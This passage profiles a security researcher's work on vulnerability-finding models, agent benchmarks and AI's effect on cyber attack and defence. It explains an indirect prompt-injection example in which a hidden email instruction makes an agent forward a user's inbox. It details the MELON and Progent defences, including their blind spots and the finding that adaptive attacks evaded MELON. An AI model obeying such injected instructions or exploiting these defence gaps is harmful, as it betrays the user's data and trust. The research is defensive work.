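| C, all flaws | 0.737 | 0.784 |
| C, types of flaw not in training | 0.776 | 0.683 |
| Java, a language not in training | 0.870 | 0.727 |

Reasoning helped with unfamiliar flaws, but the version without it scored higher on the full Python and C tests. The Java result may overstate how well the model handles a new language, because the Java tests came from Juliet, a collection of artificial programs, and the training data included Juliet programs in C and C++.

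To search a whole project, the team built an agent around the model. For each function, the agent collects the code along three randomly chosen paths through the program that lead to it. The model can then request other functions by name, which it learned to do from records of o3 performing the same task.

Nie and colleagues tested the VulnLLM-R agent on five projects from the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US military research agency DARPA. The projects were widely used programs that DARPA had modified for the contest, and they contained 25 known flaws. CodeQL found two, and RepoAudit, which combines code analysis with a language model, found one. VulnLLM-R found many more and finished each project within an hour. Fuzzing tools found relatively few flaws in 24-hour runs, but each run had only one processor core, while VulnLLM-R used a powerful graphics processor. Fuzzing also produces an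 input that triggers the flaw, whereas a warning from VulnLLM-R still needs checking.

The larger models raised many false alarms. In FreeRDP, a remote-desktop program with two known flaws, Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged 1,834 of 3,347 functions, and o3 wrongly flagged 1,057. The team counted a flaw as found if a model flagged any function that the official patch changed, so these models could find many flaws by flagging so much code. VulnLLM-R had the lowest false alarm rate of the three. It missed some flaws that the larger models found in Nginx, a web server, possibly because Nginx's code was in their training data.

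The team then ran the agent on the latest versions of five popular software projects and found 15 previously unknown vulnerabilities. This is better evidence that the agent is useful in practice, because the model could not have learned about these flaws from published reports.

### Tests for coding models and a system for building agents

*SeCodePLT* (2024) is a collection of more than 5,900 examples for testing whether models can write secure code, recognise vulnerabilities and repair them. The best of six models repaired 81 per cent of the Python flaws within five attempts, but only 19 per cent of those in C and C++. *aiXamine* (2025), a set of safety tests from another group, includes *SeCodePLT*.

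Tang and Zhu led *DevOps-Gym* (2026), with Vigna and Kruegel as co-authors. It tests agents on building and configuring software, monitoring it, fixing reported problems and writing tests. The agents did especially badly at building, configuring and monitoring software.

*OpenSage* (2026), by Li, Guo, Song and others, lets AI design an agent's structure, tools and memory, which developers usually design by hand. The researchers expect this to make agents easier to build, and recommend safeguards and audits for deployed agents.

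### Contests in fuzzing and automatic repair

In 2024, Guo, Li, Xing and two co-authors won the fuzzing competition at SBFT, a workshop on software testing. Their entry, BandFuzz, uses reinforcement learning to coordinate several fuzzing tools. The contest used mutation testing to evaluate entries, which involves making small changes to a program and checking whether a tool can expose them. According to Li, BandFuzz exposed the most changes and led on the competition's other measures.

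The AI Cyber Challenge was a contest for systems that find and repair vulnerabilities automatically. Guo lists a top-seven place from August 2024, the month of the semifinal. His team was Shellphish, a hacking group with which he also competes in security contests in his spare time. According to Li, a core member of the team, its system, ARTIPHISHELL, won $2 million in the semifinal and finished fifth in the 2025 final. Li first worked on automatic patching, then helped to train vulnerability-detection models and to build a tool that finds the causes of bugs. Neither Li nor Guo describes Guo's own work for the team.

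### Awards since 2024

Guo lists four research awards from 2024 and 2025 but does not give their amounts. In 2024 he shared an Amazon Research Award with Kruegel and received an award from FAR AI, a nonprofit that works on AI safety. Nie reports a FAR AI grant for his own research in 2024–2025. In 2025 Guo received the AI & Decentralization Innovation Award from Berkeley RDI, the centre where he had been a postdoctoral researcher, and a Machine Learning and Systems Junior Faculty Award from Google for work on the security of AI agents.

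## Security of AI agents, and the effect of AI on cyber attack and defence (2025–2026)

Indirect prompt injection is a central problem in the security of AI agents. Suppose a woman asks an agent to summarise her recent emails and post the summary to her account on Slack, a workplace chat service. One email, from a stranger, contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to the stranger's address. The agent follows the instruction and then posts the summary, so she may never notice the theft. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) gives a longer version of this example.

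Such attacks are hard to filter out because the hidden request may be harmless in itself. Forwarding emails, for example, is normal when an agent's user asks for it. A defence therefore has to work out whether a request came from the user or from the data.

### MELON: repeating a step without the user's request

Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MELON*, proposed a way to do this without training a model. Kaijie Zhu, one of Guo's doctoral students, led the work, and Guo was a co-author. Their starting point is that an agent under attack stops depending on its user. Let $T$ be the user's request, $A$ the agent's actions so far and $O$ the data its tools have returned. If a hidden instruction has taken over the agent, the probability of its next action $a$ is about the same with or without the request:

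$$P(a \mid T, A, O) \approx P(a \mid O)$$

In normal work, the request makes a large difference. MELON checks for this at every step:

1. The agent chooses its next action as usual, but MELON holds the action back.
2. MELON runs the model again on all the data the tools have returned. It replaces the user's request with a neutral prompt, which asks for a summary and tells the model to carry out any instructions in the data.
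3. MELON adds the tool calls from this masked run to a list that it keeps for the whole task. It needs the list because the agent may finish the user's work before turning to the attacker's, while the masked run goes straight to the attacker's.
4. MELON compares each tool call in the agent's next action with every call on the list. If two calls are similar enough, it stops the agent.

For the comparison, MELON describes each call in words and converts the description to a vector $\phi$. The similarity of calls $c$ and $h$ is

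$$\mathrm{sim}(c,h) = \frac{\phi(c)\cdot\phi(h)}{|\phi(c)|\,|\phi(h)|}$$

and MELON raises an alarm above 0.8. In the email example, the masked run also forwards the inbox, because that instruction is in the data. It doesn't post to Slack, because only the user asked for that. MELON would therefore stop the agent before it forwarded the inbox, and the woman wouldn't get her summary either, because the agent posts it last. If none of the emails contained a hidden instruction, MELON would let the Slack message through.

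Zhu and colleagues rejected the simpler defence of stopping the agent whenever the masked run called any tool. They reasoned that agents ignore many hidden instructions and carry on with the user's task, so stopping them in those cases would only interrupt useful work.

They tested MELON on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks for agents that handle banking, Slack, travel and office work. Pairing these with attackers' tasks gives 629 attack cases. The team ran them with four ways of wording the hidden instruction and three language models. An attack counted as successful only if the agent completed every step of the attacker's task. These are the results for GPT-4o, with the last two columns averaged over the four wordings:

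| Defence | User tasks completed, no attack | User tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.4% | 69.1% | 16.1% |
| Repeating the user's request | 83.5% | 77.9% | 9.2% |
| Choosing the permitted tools in advance | 66.0% | 65.5% | 2.3% |
| Checking the data with a second model | 81.4% | 20.8% | 1.3% |
| MELON | 68.0% | 58.8% | 0.2% |
| MELON and repeating the request | 76.3% | 68.7% | 0.3% |

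MELON stopped nearly every attack, but it also reduced the number of tasks the agent completed when there was no attack, from 78 to 66 out of 97. Combining MELON with repetition of the user's request reduced this loss from twelve tasks to four. With the other two models, MELON cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 15.8 to 0.95 per cent for o3-mini and from 28.5 to 1.3 per cent for Llama-3.3-70B.

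The most effective wording against GPT-4o presented the attacker's instruction as an important message and used the names of the user and the model. It succeeded 51 per cent of the time with no defence and 1 per cent with MELON. But MELON ends the whole task when it detects an attack, so an attacker can still stop the agent from doing its work. Under this attack, the agent completed 33 per cent of users' tasks with MELON and 54 per cent without it.

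MELON also raised false alarms on nine of the 97 harmless tasks. In all nine, the user had told the agent to follow instructions from an outside source, such as a to-do list on a web page. Zhu and colleagues argued that these were real security risks because nobody had checked the instructions. That is reasonable, but people will want agents to do such tasks. In Shi and colleagues' full example, the user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list in an email from Alice.

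The masked run roughly doubles the cost of using the model. MELON also misses attacks that work through the agent's written answer, for example by persuading the user to buy something expensive, because it checks only tool calls. Such attacks made up nearly three-quarters of the missed attacks the team examined.

Zhu and colleagues call MELON a provable defence, but the proof covers a version that the main tests did not use. This version makes $n$ masked runs with different prompts and averages their similarity scores. If attacks have an expected score of $\mu$, above the alarm threshold $\theta$, the chance of missing one is at most

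$$e^{-2n(\mu-\theta)^2}$$

With $\mu=0.7$, $\theta=0.5$ and 100 masked runs, this is about 0.03 per cent. The weak point is the assumption that attacks score above the threshold on average, because an attacker would try to lower the score. The proof also treats the masked runs as independent, although the same model reads the same data in all of them. And 100 extra runs at every step would take a lot of compute.

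The four attacks in the test used fixed wording and were not designed to evade MELON. In later tests, attackers who adapted to the defence got past it most of the time.

Progent, by Shi, Guo, Song and others, checks every tool call against rules about which tools the agent may use and how. It can also require approval for changes that loosen those rules. Progent cut the success rate of attacks on AgentDojo from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent, but *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that Progent doesn't address attacks through the agent's text and depends on the rules being correct.

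Guo's group also works from the attacker's side, building automated tools that test agents for hidden-instruction attacks and models for leaks of private data.

### Virtue AI

Guo commercialised his research on agents through Virtue AI, a startup that Bo Li, Song and Sanmi Koyejo co-founded. It sells tools that test companies' AI systems by attacking them and that check what agents read and do. The biography for Guo's December 2025 talk lists him as Head of Agent Security, while his own website describes him only as "part of Virtue AI".

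In June 2026 Meta hired Virtue AI's three co-founders and other staff for Meta Superintelligence Labs, according to Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security*. Li and Song were to report to Nat Friedman, an executive there, and Koyejo to Rob Fergus, head of Meta's research lab FAIR. Virtue AI continued under Sohaib Shaikh, previously its head of sales, according to *Virtue AI announces leadership transition to drive its mission forward*.

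Neither report names Guo. No source shows him moving to Meta, and it is unclear whether he kept his position at Virtue AI.

### Who gains more from AI, attackers or defenders?

Guo's main public statement on AI risk is *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, a paper that he, Yujin Potter, Song and others published in April 2025 and later revised. They asked whether the most capable AI models, and agents built on them, would help attackers or defenders more.

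They looked at marginal risk, meaning the threats that AI creates or worsens beyond what attackers could already do. For example, fraudulent emails existed long before language models, so the marginal risk is the extra harm if AI makes them cheaper to write or more convincing.

The team divided an attack on a computer system into seven stages to see where AI makes a difference. The table shows the assessment in the revised version, which covers work published up to August 2025.

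| Stage | What the attacker does | Use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | looks for targets and gathers information | real attackers scan systems and research victims with it |
| Weaponisation | prepares malware or a way to exploit a flaw | effective in research, but large real attacks are of simple kinds |
| Delivery | gets the attack to the victim, for example by email | real attackers guess passwords and get around two-step login |
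| Exploitation | uses a flaw to break in | writes simple exploits but can't chain several together |
| Installation | puts malware on the system | real attackers install malware with it, but don't use it to keep the malware there |
| Command and control | sets up a remote connection | mostly research, apart from the theft of login details |
| Action on objectives | steals data or causes damage | a growing number of real attacks, some with large losses |

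AI had a larger effect on attacks that deceive people. In Hong Kong, criminals used a deepfake to impersonate a chief financial officer on a video call and stole $25 million. Potter and colleagues also cited a 135 per cent rise in attacks based on deception after ChatGPT became popular, though the timing alone doesn't show that AI caused it. Defenders had begun to use AI to detect attacks and look for flaws, but the team found no measurable effect on repairing flaws or installing patches.

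Potter and colleagues expected attackers to gain more from AI than defenders in the short term. Many defensive tools are equally useful for attack. A model that finds flaws for a developer to patch can also find them for a criminal to exploit. By this argument, Guo's VulnLLM-R could help either side.

Attackers can also tolerate more mistakes than defenders can. If an attack fails, they can try again or choose another target, but a defender who misses one attack may lose the whole system. Because language models make errors that are hard to predict, they are easier for attackers to adopt than for defenders.

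Defenders are also slower, because they have to test a patch, check that it works with other software and install it everywhere, which takes hospitals an average of 471 days. Meanwhile, attackers can study the published patch to work out how to break into systems that don't have it. If AI also makes attacks cheaper and more frequent, organisations with little money may give up some of their protections.

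A more speculative argument is that, because of the randomness of AI models, attackers and defenders searching the same program may find different flaws. Defenders could therefore spend more on the search and still miss flaws that attackers found.

Potter and colleagues thought the advantage might shift towards defenders in the long run. AI companies could give defenders early access to new models. As defenders found and patched more flaws, attackers would need more resources to find the rest. AI could also reduce the work needed to prove mathematically that a program is free of certain flaws. Such a proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, took tens of person-years. Stronger law enforcement might deter some attackers as well. Much of this depends on getting patches installed, and AI had helped least with that.

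To address these problems, Potter and colleagues recommended that security benchmarks use real software that agents can run. They wanted AI developers to test models more thoroughly before release and be more open about how they build them. They also called for agents with provable security and better public education about AI-based attacks. Finally, they recommended defensive agents that decide their own sequence of steps, although Guo's PatchPilot had done well with a fixed procedure.

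The revision changed the evidence more than the conclusion. The early version relied on published research and benchmark results, and predicted outright that attackers would benefit more in the short term. The later version describes a more systematic review of 34 benchmarks and 183 papers, and adds a survey of experts. Respondents expected the balance to favour attackers by 31.7 per cent within two years, 12.8 per cent within five and 0.46 per cent within ten. Only 34 people completed the survey, and the team recruited them through colleagues' professional networks, so these figures are much less precise than they appear.

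The best AI systems' score on SWE-bench Verified rose quickly, from more than 55 per cent in an early version of the paper to more than 70 per cent in the revised one. Guo's publication list shows him as the first of six authors, but the revised paper lists Potter first, credits the two equally and adds two researchers from Google.

### Project Glasswing as a test of the forecast

In April 2026 some defenders got the early access that Potter and colleagues had hoped for. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave a group of large US firms Claude Mythos Preview, a model much better than public ones at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The firms could use it to defend their own and open-source software.

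The model had already made part of the 2025 assessment out of date. According to Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, the model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts, although nobody was defending the network. On ExploitGym, a benchmark Guo co-wrote, it produced working exploits for 157 of 898 real vulnerabilities.

Thomas Mosk, of Queen Mary University of London, studied what early access did for the firms. He compared 13 Glasswing firms with 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic bars from its models, over the six months before and after the launch. He estimated

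$$\log(1+N_{it}) = \alpha_i + \delta_t + \beta\,G_{it} + \varepsilon_{it}$$

where $N_{it}$ is the number of flaws in firm $i$'s products that became public in month $t$. The term $\alpha_i$ allows for each firm's usual number, $\delta_t$ for changes that affect all firms in a given month, and $\varepsilon_{it}$ for everything else. $G_{it}$ is 1 once a firm has access and 0 otherwise.

The estimate of $\beta$ was 0.784. Since $e^{0.784}$ is about 2.19, access raised disclosures by about 120 per cent relative to the Chinese firms, or about 36 more flaws per firm each month. Disclosures of high-impact flaws rose by about 150 per cent. The number of flaws credited to a firm's own staff rose from about 4 a month to 32, which is the best evidence that the model was responsible. Reports from outside researchers, who had no access, also roughly tripled.

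The size of the effect depends on the comparison group. The Chinese firms are smaller and follow different disclosure rules. Compared with 26 large firms from other countries, the Glasswing firms' disclosures rose by only about 40 per cent. However, this comparison ends in May 2026, before Anthropic gave more organisations access.

The firms fixed reported flaws as quickly as before, which is better than expected from Potter and colleagues' argument about slow repairs. But there may be a hidden backlog. Anthropic said its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws within a month, most of them still undisclosed, while Mosk's estimate amounts to about 470 extra disclosures a month. Mosk also couldn't observe whether users installed the patches.

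Mosk found no evidence that attackers exploited the additional flaws, although more disclosures give them more information. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4 per cent of the Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of disclosure. That share then fell by about two-thirds relative to the Chinese firms. Attackers still exploited about 6.5 of each month's disclosed flaws within three months, so the share fell because the number of disclosures grew. Mosk called the decline "suggestive rather than established". He could rule out a doubling of attacks, but the numbers were too small to rule out a moderate rise or fall.

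The study also doesn't show that the firms found flaws that attackers would otherwise have used. If they had, the number of zero-days (flaws that attackers exploit before disclosure) should have fallen. It didn't change, but six months may be too short to tell, because attackers had probably prepared most of these exploits before the launch.

The attackers also had no access to Mythos Preview. Mosk's results therefore support the argument that early access helps defenders, and the benefit arrived sooner than Potter and colleagues expected. The results don't settle the forecast that attackers will gain more in the short term, because that depends on what happens once attackers have comparable models.
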